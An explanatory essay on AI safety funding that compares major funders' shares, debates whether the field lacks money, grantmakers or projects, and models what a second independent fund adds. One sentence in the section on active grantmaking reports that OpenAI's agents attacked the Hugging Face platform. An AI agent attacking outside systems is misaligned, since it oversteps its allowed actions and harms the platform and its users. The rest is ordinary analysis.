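# Do new AI safety funders add value, or duplicate the grantmakers that exist?

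## Who pays for AI safety work, and how did the question of new funds arise?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. AI companies and governments pay for part of this work. Charities, university groups and small research organisations do much of the rest using donations, most of which pass through a few organisations that choose grants on behalf of rich donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), directs more than half of the total. Since at least 2023, researchers and grantmakers have disagreed about whether people with money or time to offer should set up new funds or help existing ones grow. A new fund may find projects that others overlook and gives applicants another place to apply, but it may also take up scarce experts' time by having them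 judge the same applications again.

### How a grant is made

A donor is the person or institution whose money pays for a grant. Donors can choose projects themselves, but most large donors in this field give through a fund, which is an organisation or programme with its own process for choosing grants. The people at a fund who find, investigate and recommend grants are grantmakers, and the recipient of a grant is the grantee.

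Most of the money at Coefficient Giving comes from Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Coefficient's staff investigate projects and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for them. Much of the argument about AI safety funding takes place on the forum of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. A commenter there, under lukeprog's *Quick takes*, recalled that Good Ventures used to turn down almost none of Coefficient's recommendations, so people treated a recommendation and a grant as the same thing, but said the relationship had since changed a good deal. Recommendations also need approval inside the fund. cb, a forum user who writes as a member of a grantmaking staff, attributed slow decisions to the senior people who must sign off on each grant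 and have little time to do it.

Other funds divide the work differently, according to the profiles in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Longview Philanthropy mainly advises. Its staff design a giving strategy for a wealthy client and recommend grants, and the client pays. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. In SFF's S-Process, several evaluators rank projects, the funders choose how far to follow each evaluator, and an algorithm computes the grants. SFF also practises regranting, in which about 40 chosen individuals each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to grant on their own judgement.

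Passive grantmaking means judging the proposals that applicants send in. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026, does this very quickly. The form for one of its Rapid Grants, worth up to $20,000, takes about 15 minutes to fill in, and applicants get an answer in five days on average. Active grantmaking means deciding what project should exist, finding someone to lead it, and funding it. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, is largely active. Its staff published a list of organisations they want to see and invited founders to come forward, offering sums from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

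However a fund receives proposals, it has a funding bar, which is the expected value per dollar below which it rejects a proposal. A project has room for more funding if it could use more money without falling below that bar.

Two more terms, "displacement" and "additional" money, matter for judging a new funder. Suppose a research group needs $1 million and Coefficient Giving would have paid all of it. A new fund gives the group $400,000, and Coefficient cuts its own grant to $600,000. This is displacement, which means that one funder's grant leads another to give less to the same project. The group is no richer, but AI safety as a whole may still have gained. The new fund's money is additional if it would not have reached AI safety work without the fund, for example because the donor would have given it to an opera house. Coefficient can then spend what it saved on the next project in its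 queue. The value of the new fund's grant is the value of that next project, which may be much less than the value of the group the fund supported. If the donor would otherwise have given through Coefficient, the money is not additional.

### The main funders and their shares

Manifund, a grants platform that Austin Chen founded in 2023, keeps the fullest current list of funders and is itself one of the newer funds on it. The table gives the list's figures as of 1 November 2026. Staff numbers include only people who work on AI safety, and the last row is a simple sum.

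| Funder | Moved in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 1 |
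| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | 2 |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |
| Sum | about $566M | about $1.85B | 140 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving moved 72% of the money in 2025 and will move 54% in 2026. Its share falls even though its own giving more than doubles, because the other twelve's combined giving rises from about $157 million to about $852 million.

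That fall is uncertain because the largest part of the other funders' growth is Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes biological and cyber defence and the effects of AI on young people, but by 1 November it had not published a list of grantees. Coefficient's share for 2026 is 62% if the foundation is excluded and 58% if only the $130 million is counted.

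Coefficient's own billion is also uncertain, because it is allocated to catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics. If more than about $150 million of it goes to causes other than AI, Coefficient's share drops below half. Its funding could also be undercounted, since it does not publish every grant. Manifund found that the public database omits a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and a two-year grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research. The 2025 total is probably too low because it comes from the same kind of public list. However, there is no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If all of that fell in 2025, Coefficient's share for the year was 69%.

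Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund's compilers call many of their numbers best guesses and doubt that the overlaps change the overall picture. That seems right for the big funders' shares, but less so for the small funders' shares, because a single transfer can be a large part of a small funder's giving for the year.

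Counted by donor rather than by fund, the field is slightly more concentrated than it looks in the table, because Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient. He supplied $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026, against Tallinn's $34 million. At launch, he was also due to give about $5 million to the first round at Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses a version of the S-Process. If nearly all of Coefficient's billion comes from Good Ventures, then the Moskovitz and Tuna fortune is the source of roughly 56% of the 2026 total.

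For someone with a project and no connections, the amount available through general applications may be more informative. Six of the thirteen funds take such applications: SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to distribute $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient runs open calls on particular themes, such as training programmes and events, but finds most of its grants through its own research. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis also search for projects themselves, and seldom or never fund unsolicited proposals.

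The funders also make grants of very different sizes. Coefficient's 232 listed grants of 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, SFF's about $390,000 and Manifund's about $41,000. BlueDot's 1,276 grants so far have averaged about $7,000. A fund that provides less than 1% of the money can therefore be the first funder many people meet.

The staff column is even rougher. Coefficient employs 217 people across all its causes, and 43 of the 119 who work on grants are on AI teams. Manifund added a share of the support staff to reach 75. SFF's ten are its permanent employees and don't include the twelve part-time recommenders who judged the 2026 applications. The column also leaves out the fifteen part-time evaluators Lightcone Commons relies on.

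Manifund's table covers only thirteen funders, while its separate grants database, Trace, covers more than 800. The table omits, among others, the chip maker NVIDIA, which in October 2026 promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It also excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments pay their own researchers, so the shares above cover only grantmaking by the main philanthropic funders.

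### From few funders to many

In 2017, people seeking grants for AI safety work had few funders to approach. Of the funders in the table for which Manifund gives a start date, only Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund were active by then. The Long-Term Future Fund began that year as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and is now the Transformative AI Fund. Longview followed in 2018, and SFF and Macroscopic in 2019. These dates are weak evidence because the table omits funds that have closed, but with so few funders in the field, a new one could not have duplicated much.

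By early 2022 money seemed plentiful. *EA and the current funding situation* put the potential assets behind Coefficient two years earlier at $14 billion, and the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, at an estimated $24 billion. He intended to give nearly all of it away. The hard part was finding things to spend the money on. A team at the think tank Rethink Priorities spent much of 2022 trying to identify and launch "megaprojects", which could absorb very large sums.

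FTX collapsed in November 2022, and so did its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund. Rethink Priorities said it moved away from megaprojects in 2023 because the funding landscape had changed. The same team soon sought a much smaller amount on Manifund's platform to hire one temporary research fellow, and a reader there questioned the budget of $61,000 for five months. Several small funds opened in 2023, including Manifund's, and people began to debate in writing that year whether new funds would solve the shortage of money.

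AI safety funders have several times as much to spend in 2026 as they did in 2023. SFF expected its main round to distribute between $14 million and $28 million, but it recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons announced a first round of perhaps $15 million to $25 million in July, and by November it expected about $45 million. In September the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund. The question of new funds arose because money was short. That shortage has ended, so the answers people gave in 2023 need to be checked again.

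### Two early statements of the debate

*Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* (Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon, 2023), published on 21 June 2023, lists twenty ideas for new organisations that might lower the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon worked on the Rethink Priorities team that had given up megaprojects. They described the list as quick work. Three researchers sifted about 300 ideas in about 100 hours, and Rethink Priorities guessed that after another five to ten hours of study, it would drop any given idea about 40% of the time. None of the five ideas rated highest concerned funding.

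A reader asked about that, and Jam Kraprayoon later replied in a comment. He wrote that when the team drew up its first list, it was not clear that AI safety lacked money more than it lacked talented people or good ideas. He now found it more plausible that new sources of funding would be valuable. Funders had raised their standards, he explained, so more money would support projects that had recently become too marginal to fund. Mainstream foundations had also started to take an interest in AI, so there were new donors to win. He had no strong view on whether additional money should go into a new fund or to existing grantmakers. He was excited about new grantmakers such as Manifund that were trying out ways to be more responsive to applicants, and he wanted to see the right person teach mainstream donors about AI safety.

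The comment is sometimes vague, but it separates the question of whether the field needs more donors from the question of whether it needs more organisations, which later writers often conflate. Kraprayoon believed the field needed more donors, but one can agree and still be undecided about organisations. He also had an interest in the matter, because his team was seeking funding when it published the list, including from Manifund, the newcomer he praised.

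A few months later, Ryan Greenblatt made the case for strengthening the existing grantmakers in a comment from November or December 2023 on abrahamrowe's *A robust earning to give ecosystem is better for EA* (2023). That post argues for having more people take ordinary paid jobs in order to donate. Greenblatt thought that researchers like himself, when considering whether to give their own money to AI safety projects, generally should not try to outguess professional grantmakers. In his view, grantmakers in technical AI safety typically knew far more than he did about what was promising, and they also knew things that have little to do with research: what else the money could buy at that moment, what might go wrong, and whether private information made an applicant look untrustworthy.

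Greenblatt concluded from this that a shortage of grantmakers with technical knowledge was holding back technical AI safety funding. He did not think a lack of variety among grantmaking organisations was the limit, at least at the margin at that time. Another commenter objected that Coefficient could not evaluate everything and preferred applicants with a track record, so outsiders could do good by funding people who had none yet. Greenblatt replied that both points were better reasons for more people to work at Coefficient than for researchers to make grants part-time.

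Greenblatt's reply answers one half of the objection better than the other. Hiring is the obvious remedy for a fund that misses good projects because it has too few staff, provided it can find people and wants them, but a fund that misses them because it prefers a track record will go on missing them if its new staff apply the same preference. He allowed for this, writing that new organisations could look considerably better once Coefficient had as many technical grantmakers as it could use, and that he might already favour them if he strongly disagreed with Coefficient's technical judgement, which to a reasonable extent he did not. A reader who distrusts Coefficient's view of the research could therefore accept his whole argument and still start a fund.

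Greenblatt's position may also shape his view. He is on the technical staff of Redwood Research, to which Coefficient has since granted more than $70 million. He may still be right about the shortage of grantmakers, but a grantee in good standing has less reason than a rejected applicant to notice what a funder overlooks.

### Three things that "new funder" can mean

People disagree partly because "funder" can mean a donor, a team of grantmakers or a procedure for choosing grants. Any of these can be new while the others are old, and the funds of 2026 include most combinations.

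The OpenAI Foundation is a new donor. Its money comes from a stake in OpenAI and previously had no way to reach AI safety grants. It is also hiring a new team, though it offers no way to apply for grants. Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn in SFF's 2026 round, was new to SFF but not to the field. His $29 million added to SFF's funds, but it increased total AI safety funding only if he would not otherwise have given it through Coefficient.

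BlueDot is closer to a new team working with an existing donor's money. In September 2026 Coefficient, already a large backer of BlueDot, handed over its programme of grants for people changing careers, along with a further grant to fund it. People who would have applied to Coefficient now apply to BlueDot, where different people assess them. The Transformative AI Fund is similar. It succeeded the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, and about $0.9 million of the old fund's remaining money helped start it. A full-time head, Lowe Lundin, replaced the previous managers.

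Lightcone Commons is mainly a new procedure. Its organisers rebuilt the S-Process to make applying and evaluating faster, and they aim to run a round every month. The known donors, including Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, had all given to AI safety before. Some of the fifteen evaluators are also familiar, including Lundin and Caleb Parikh, who advises the Transformative AI Fund. The same person may therefore read an applicant's forms for both.

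The case for a new funder depends on whether it brings new money or only a team and a method. If an investor would give €50 million to AI safety through either his own fund or Coefficient, the case for his own fund rests on better choices, speed, or projects that Coefficient would not support, partly because of restrictions from Good Ventures. If he would give only through his own fund, the whole sum counts in that fund's favour. A founder with a team and a method but no donor will probably raise money from people who already give to AI safety. Little of that money is additional, so the value of the fund depends almost entirely on whether its team chooses better than the grantmakers who would otherwise have spent it.

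## Is the shortage one of money, grantmakers or projects?

A new donor brings money and a new team brings grantmakers. Which of them helps depends on what AI safety is short of.

A simple model makes the question easier to handle. In any year, funders cannot place more money than donors make available. Nor can they place more than their grantmakers have time for, or more than good projects can absorb. The smallest of these amounts is the total:

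Money placed = min(M, G × c, R)

M is the money available, G is the number of grantmakers, c is the amount each can grant in a year, and R is the total additional funding that projects above the funding bar could use.

As a hypothetical example, suppose donors offer $1 billion, 50 grantmakers can each grant $15 million, and good projects could use far more. The grantmakers grant $750 million and the other $250 million goes unspent. A new donor with $100 million and no grantmakers would add nothing to the total granted, while five more grantmakers would add $75 million. But if good projects can use only $700 million, the 50 grantmakers already have spare capacity, and neither the new donor nor the extra grantmakers would raise the total.

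The model treats the field as one pot of money, but each fund has its own budget and staff. Suppose one fund has $900 million and 40 grantmakers, while another has $100 million and ten. The large fund places $600 million and leaves $300 million idle. The small one has enough staff to place $150 million, so another $50 million would all reach projects. A field can therefore be short of grantmakers overall and still contain funds that are short of money.

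The limits also affect one another. A fund can raise c by investigating each grant less, or raise R by lowering its bar, though either may make the average grant worse. A grantmaker can also raise R by persuading a capable person to start an organisation. Most of the disagreement in 2026 was about how strong these effects are.

### The case for a shortage of grantmakers

Julian Hazell spent two and a half years making AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving. Soon after leaving, he estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in neighbouring roles raised the estimate to 70–90. Manifund's later count of 140 covers more kinds of staff, but Coefficient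 alone has 43 grant staff on its AI teams, which would already be within Hazell's 30 to 60 range, so that range is probably too low by now.

Hazell wrote that he regularly saw proposals that plausibly cleared the bar for funding wait too long or get rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Ideas for new projects went unexplored for the same reason. He also argued that more grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors give more readily when skilled people can find and vet projects. In a comment, he used old staff lists to show that Coefficient's programme staff for global catastrophic risks doubled between 2019 and 2022, then grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 by the end of 2025. He thought funding was growing quite a bit faster than staff.

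Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog on the forum), who works on the same Coefficient team, made the case more urgently in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. His colleagues expected to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI work that year and were also advising dozens of other funders. He thought a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and might move more than $100 million. Yet Coefficient routinely closed hiring rounds with fewer hires than planned. He wrote that when it hired one fewer person, the millions of dollars that person would have granted usually sat in an account for another year.

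Muehlhauser and Hazell were both recruiting when they wrote. Muehlhauser's post advertised jobs on Coefficient's AI teams, and Hazell, who was about to join the Astralis Foundation, ended his with a list of places to apply. They also knew things that outsiders don't, and Hazell's account of the queue is first-hand. But he didn't say how many good proposals were lost, and Muehlhauser's $1 billion is the amount he expected to place, so it doesn't show how much would go unspent. Manifund's November list still had Coefficient giving $1 billion in 2026, but that figure may repeat Muehlhauser's forecast, and he may have already allowed for the staff shortage.

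The growth of Coefficient's technical AI safety team comes closer to testing whether good projects are scarce. Coefficient says the team tripled its headcount over about a year and increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, while the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had been running out, the extra staff should have found worse ones. However, the people who made the grants also judged their impact, and the supply of good applicants may have grown that year for other reasons.

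In an earlier comment, Peter Favaloro, who set up a new technical team at Coefficient, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical funding. But when he and his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. The two accounts are consistent if grantmakers had to help bring about many of the later projects. Jake Mendel of the technical team, whom Hazell quotes, says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls for particular research, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. Caleb Parikh, who advises the Transformative AI Fund, doubts that evaluators' time is the main limit.

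### Why do well-known groups still need money?

The writer Scott Alexander found the shortage hard to square with his own experience. In a comment under Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations, including the evaluation group METR and the training programme MATS, that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. He had sometimes served as a temporary evaluator for SFF. Its evaluators, he wrote, look into applicants for a month or two, then direct millions of dollars on common-sense grounds, such as that a group seems good and lacks money. He argued that if this approach works, grantmaking is easy and Coefficient should be able to do it too. If grantmaking is really so hard, then SFF is doing harm and should stop.

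Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why one that Coefficient admires might still lack money:

- The group wants a variety of funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer than Coefficient's own.
- It could spend more and do some good, but the extra spending would fall below Coefficient's bar.
- It has recently become able to use more money, and Coefficient cannot re-examine every grantee every few months.
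- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or expansion that nobody has time to investigate.

Only the last two describe a shortage of grantmakers. A group that falls below the bar reflects a shortage of good projects, and a group that wants other funders lacks money from a particular kind of donor, which a new donor could supply but a larger Coefficient could not. Muehlhauser did not say how common each case was. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five groups, most of them within the past year, so it had not overlooked those groups altogether.

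Muehlhauser also questioned whether SFF's method works as well as Alexander assumed. What he knew about some of SFF's grantees made him pessimistic about them, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same decisions. A reader suggested that he tell SFF which applicants fell into which category. That would cost far less than a new hire, if Coefficient is allowed to share what it knows.

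The quick method does well, at least in the amount of money it moves for the labour involved. Twelve part-time recommenders judged the applications for SFF's $63 million main round of 2026. If each worked full-time for two months, they spent two years of labour, or one year for every $31 million. That roughly equals the low end of what Muehlhauser expects from a new Coefficient grantmaker. This estimate leaves out SFF's permanent staff and doesn't measure how good the grants were. Still, the estimate makes it hard to believe that a fund with a billion dollars lacks the labour to give more money to groups it already knows and likes.

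Muehlhauser's better answer to Alexander is that his team would probably spend most of the time gained by hiring on working out strategy and on active grantmaking. As far as he knew, nearly all of SFF's grants were responses to applications. If so, Coefficient can be short of people even if Alexander is right that passive grantmaking is fairly easy.

### Too few grantmakers, or too high a standard?

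Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter under Muehlhauser's post, doubted that there was a shortage at all. He extrapolated from published estimates of the field's size to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and assumed 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers each. If the average organisation has ten employees, each grantmaker would cover about three organisations. He expected a typical grantmaker to manage many more, particularly since many grants are renewals and need less review. The true load would be even lighter, because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grant.

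The forum user cb, who identifies in the thread as a Coefficient grantmaker, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio measured the wrong thing. cb would instead compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in AI safety if funded, and said that much of Coefficient's work consists of drawing such people in. Abramovitch was not convinced, writing that if there were one grantmaker per worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves, so the ratio must be somewhat informative. A fund with more money than it can place may also just have a lot of money, and its staff might do more good by running projects.

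His ratio does show that the field has enough people to look after the organisations that exist. Hazell had already argued, in a comment under his own post, that the number of workers partly depends on the number of grantmakers. One would expect a low ratio if grantmakers are building a field, but also if there are too many of them, so we can't tell from the ratio which is happening.

In May, Muehlhauser explained that Coefficient had extended the deadline for these jobs because it had too few applications. In June, a user called Schizoid Rentoid posted Coefficient's rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications. Several readers concluded that the shortage of grantmakers was imaginary. The number alone doesn't prove that, since very few of the applicants may be good grantmakers, and the roles also covered biosecurity. It does show that Coefficient's hiring standard is part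 of why grantmakers are scarce.

Robi Rahman asked in May why Coefficient did not offer a vacant job to the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it hires nobody below its bar, partly because managers have little time. Hazell had described the same limit, writing that many bright young people apply but experienced people who can set a strategy and manage others are much scarcer. Funds are also cautious about whom they trust with large sums, because a busy manager can check a draft research paper more easily than a grantmaker's judgement. Hazell added that Coefficient had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

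A manager's time can limit hiring. Suppose a runner-up could place $30 million a year but would take up a fifth of the time of a manager who personally places $100 million. Hiring the runner-up would increase the amount the fund places by $10 million a year. If the runner-up needed a third of the manager's time, the amount would instead fall by about $3 million. Rahman responded that Coefficient should then hire more managers, but it has the most trouble finding experienced people. Training its own takes time, though perhaps not very much. Muehlhauser named four people whom his team hired during or soon after their studies, and said that all of them moved a lot of money within 18 months.

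Peter Slattery, who has discussed the problem with Coefficient staff, suggested that Coefficient let promising people make very small grants, watch how they do, and gradually increase their budgets. This would provide some evidence of whether the candidates it narrowly rejected would make good grantmakers.

A commenter named Buhl asked why Coefficient was hiring rather than investigating its grants less thoroughly. In the model, less thorough investigation raises c, the amount each grantmaker can place. Hazell replied at the end of June that, as far as he could tell, funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before.

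Funds differ enormously in how many grants they make per staff member. BlueDot Impact has made well over a thousand small grants with one member of staff on AI safety, while Coefficient's list for 2025 comes to about five grants for each of its current AI grant staff. A $160 million grant should get more scrutiny than a $7,000 one, but there is a lot of room between those two levels of scrutiny. Making grants faster does create problems that better judgement cannot remove. Jay K, another commenter, pointed out that legal and administrative work grows roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size, and that funders may rule out projects that exceed their limits on overhead or put their reputation at risk. A careless grant can also do harm. One reader cited Coefficient's past grant to OpenAI, which he thought looked fairly terrible in hindsight.

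### Does active grantmaking work?

In a July comment on the same post, Aaron Scher asked when it would ever not be a good time to hire grantmakers, since nearly everyone thinks their own organisation needs more capacity. He described four situations a fund might be in.

| Strong applicants | Money | What Scher thinks should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Little | Grantmakers matter for deciding who gets the money, but the field may not need many |
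| Many | Plenty | Existing grantmakers can set a fairly low bar; more of them would help handle demand and keep out harmful projects |
| Few | Little | Grantmakers should do direct work, or perhaps raise money |
| Few | Plenty | Unclear; perhaps funds should stop hiring and grantmakers should move to direct work |

Scher thought Coefficient's situation was closest to having plenty of money but few strong applicants. In the model, R is then the smallest quantity, and adding people to read applications would not help. Jay K thought the field might have many strong applicants, depending on how broadly one defines useful work. Hazell's account of good proposals stuck in the queue supports Jay K's view, at least for AI governance, while Muehlhauser's statement that many critical gaps had drawn no good applications supports Scher's.

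If Scher is right, the case for more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works. In the example where good projects can absorb only $700 million, a fund might hire five people. If each of them finds a founder whose new organisation can use $10 million a year, R rises to $750 million. The existing staff have just enough capacity to place that amount, so the hires have added $50 million. If none of the five finds such a founder, the fund has gained nothing and the field has lost five people who could have been doing research or running a project. Scher expected active grantmaking to be very hard, because in his experience most attempts to build up a field are hard, and he had not seen evidence that would justify confidence.

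Muehlhauser reports strong success so far. He writes that much of it came from finding people outside his colleagues' own circles who then built large organisations to fill important gaps. He names none of them and gives no success rate. Available founders are scarce too, but he thinks grantmakers can find more by searching longer. He also concedes that finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. So even a successful move towards active grantmaking would lower c while raising R.

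Hazell's most detailed example is MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to the programme that MATS grew out of, which was then a side project of some students. The first group under the MATS name had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is an impressive return on a small grant, but weak evidence for active grantmaking, because the students came up with the idea and Coefficient backed them early. MATS also accepts so few applicants that many of its alumni might have entered the field anyway.

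Other examples are more relevant but smaller. Mendel encouraged a company called Theorem to make its plans more ambitious. A colleague of cb's worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of pressing problems in information security, and Heron then started programmes to address them. Jay K suggested several possible successes, including many of the organisations Convergent Research has launched to solve particular scientific problems, but thought experience in the for-profit world might count against the approach. Hazell says many of the most impressive cases he knows are too sensitive to describe, and advises anyone considering a job in the field to ask grantmakers for more evidence.

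Redwood Research may be the most consequential case. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient helped it get started. In 2026, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy. The case supports the claim that grants can create useful organisations, but it doesn't show whether the idea for Redwood came from a grantmaker or from its founders.

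These are all successes chosen by people who know the field, so they don't show how often the method fails. A high failure rate might not matter. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger compares much of Coefficient's giving to venture capital, where perhaps 1% of the bets produce the value of a whole portfolio. On that view, one Redwood could make up for many failed searches, but a few successes are also compatible with almost any average result. To answer Scher, Coefficient would need to publish how many organisations it has tried to start, how many opened and lasted, and how much staff time each took. Project Tailwind could eventually supply such figures, but it opened only in September 2026.

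### What happens if AI fortunes reach philanthropy?

So far M has been about $1 billion for Coefficient and under $2 billion for the main funders together. Several forecasts suggest that far more money could become available. In the most widely quoted, *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026), Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth would add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended giving. For the lower figure, she added up the holdings of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's seven founders and Anthropic's employees. The foundation's 26% of OpenAI was worth about $220 billion at the valuation of the time, and the three holdings together were worth about $370 billion. Spending a tenth of that each year gives $37 billion.

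In his interview with Smith, Berger derived his estimate of roughly $40 billion a year from Ransohoff's model, so it is not independent confirmation. He assumed that both companies would list on the stock market in 2026 and that the new donors would spend 10% of their assets a year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, also treats the figure as a projection that depends on the listings. Berger told Asterisk in July that the range of possible outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests.

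The rate of spending matters as much as the valuations. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who debated Berger at the Asterisk event, said that even wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year. At that rate, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce about $4 billion to $6 billion a year. At 5%, the minimum that American private foundations must pay out, it would produce $18.5 billion. Reich worries most about donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but never require them to pass the money on. Berger replied that these accounts pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted that rough figure but noted that some accounts pay out nothing for years. He also said that Ransohoff's estimate could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have a strong reason to spend before it does.

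Only Anthropic has listed so far. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion including stock options and similar claims, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The shares closed their first day at about $97, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reported. OpenAI may follow as early as 2027. Its foundation can make grants before then, and Reich said the foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

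Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, stresses that this promise is not binding and that all of Anthropic's planned giving rises and falls with the share price. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports estimates by the news site TechCrunch for three further sources: about $80 billion in shares held by a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion that employees may have pledged, and $53 billion that the company would give to match their gifts. The Public Benefit Fund is meant to spread the benefits of AI, and its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. The employees' money matters more for AI safety, because TechCrunch's interviews suggest that it will probably go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective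 altruism.

Little of the money from Anthropic employees can arrive at once. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the listing and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they must schedule each sale in advance, many of them at least 60 days ahead. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027.

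The forecasts also cover every cause from malaria to farm animals. But if AI safety received only a twentieth of Ransohoff's $37 billion, that would add as much as the thirteen main funders expect to distribute in 2026. In the invented example, if the money available triples to $3 billion over three years and the number of grantmakers grows as fast as Coefficient's programme staff did after 2022, the 50 grantmakers become 100 to 125. At $15 million each, they would place between $1.5 billion and $1.9 billion, leaving more than a third of the money unspent.

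Grantmakers could close that gap by making larger grants. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than one grantmaker would allocate in ten years at the invented rate. But larger grants only help if enough organisations can spend such sums well, so R becomes the limit. Ransohoff thought the main question was whether funders would find enough compelling initiatives, and that the money would go unspent if they didn't. *the third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* rejects that claim but agrees with her that philanthropy will need many more people to allocate money and to build projects.

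If even a modest part of the forecast comes true, a donor who brings only money will add less than one would today. The exception is a donor who funds work that existing funders cannot or will not support, since that kind of money may stay scarce however much the total grows. Grantmakers would become more valuable, but mainly those who can find founders and help organisations grow. At the Asterisk event, Berger concluded that donors with cash in hand should spend faster now, because there may be fewer gaps to fill once more money arrives, and because they can pay to build the organisations that will have to absorb that money.

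## Does a second, independent fund find good projects that the first one misses?

Every grantmaker sometimes rejects a project that would have done well. A second fund that reads the same proposals may back some of the good ones that the first rejected. It will also make its own mistakes, including funding projects that the first fund was right to reject.

### What a second approval adds

Suppose n funds read the same proposal. Each approves it with probability p, and no fund's decision depends on another's. The chance that all of them refuse is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one approves is:

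1 − (1 − p)^n

A good project with a 60% chance of approval at each fund has an 84% chance of at least one approval from two independent funds and a 94% chance from three. Adding funds also raises the chance that a bad project is approved. One with a 10% chance at each fund has a 19% chance with two funds and a 27% chance with three.

As an invented example, suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good and each fund has these same chances of approving good and bad ones. On average, one fund backs 12 good projects and 8 bad ones, while two funds together back 16.8 good and 15.2 bad. The second fund therefore adds 4.8 good projects and 7.2 bad ones. Good projects make up 60% of the first fund's grants but only 40% of what the second adds. The second fund judges proposals equally well, but it can only add projects that the first rejected, and just 8 of those 80 are good.

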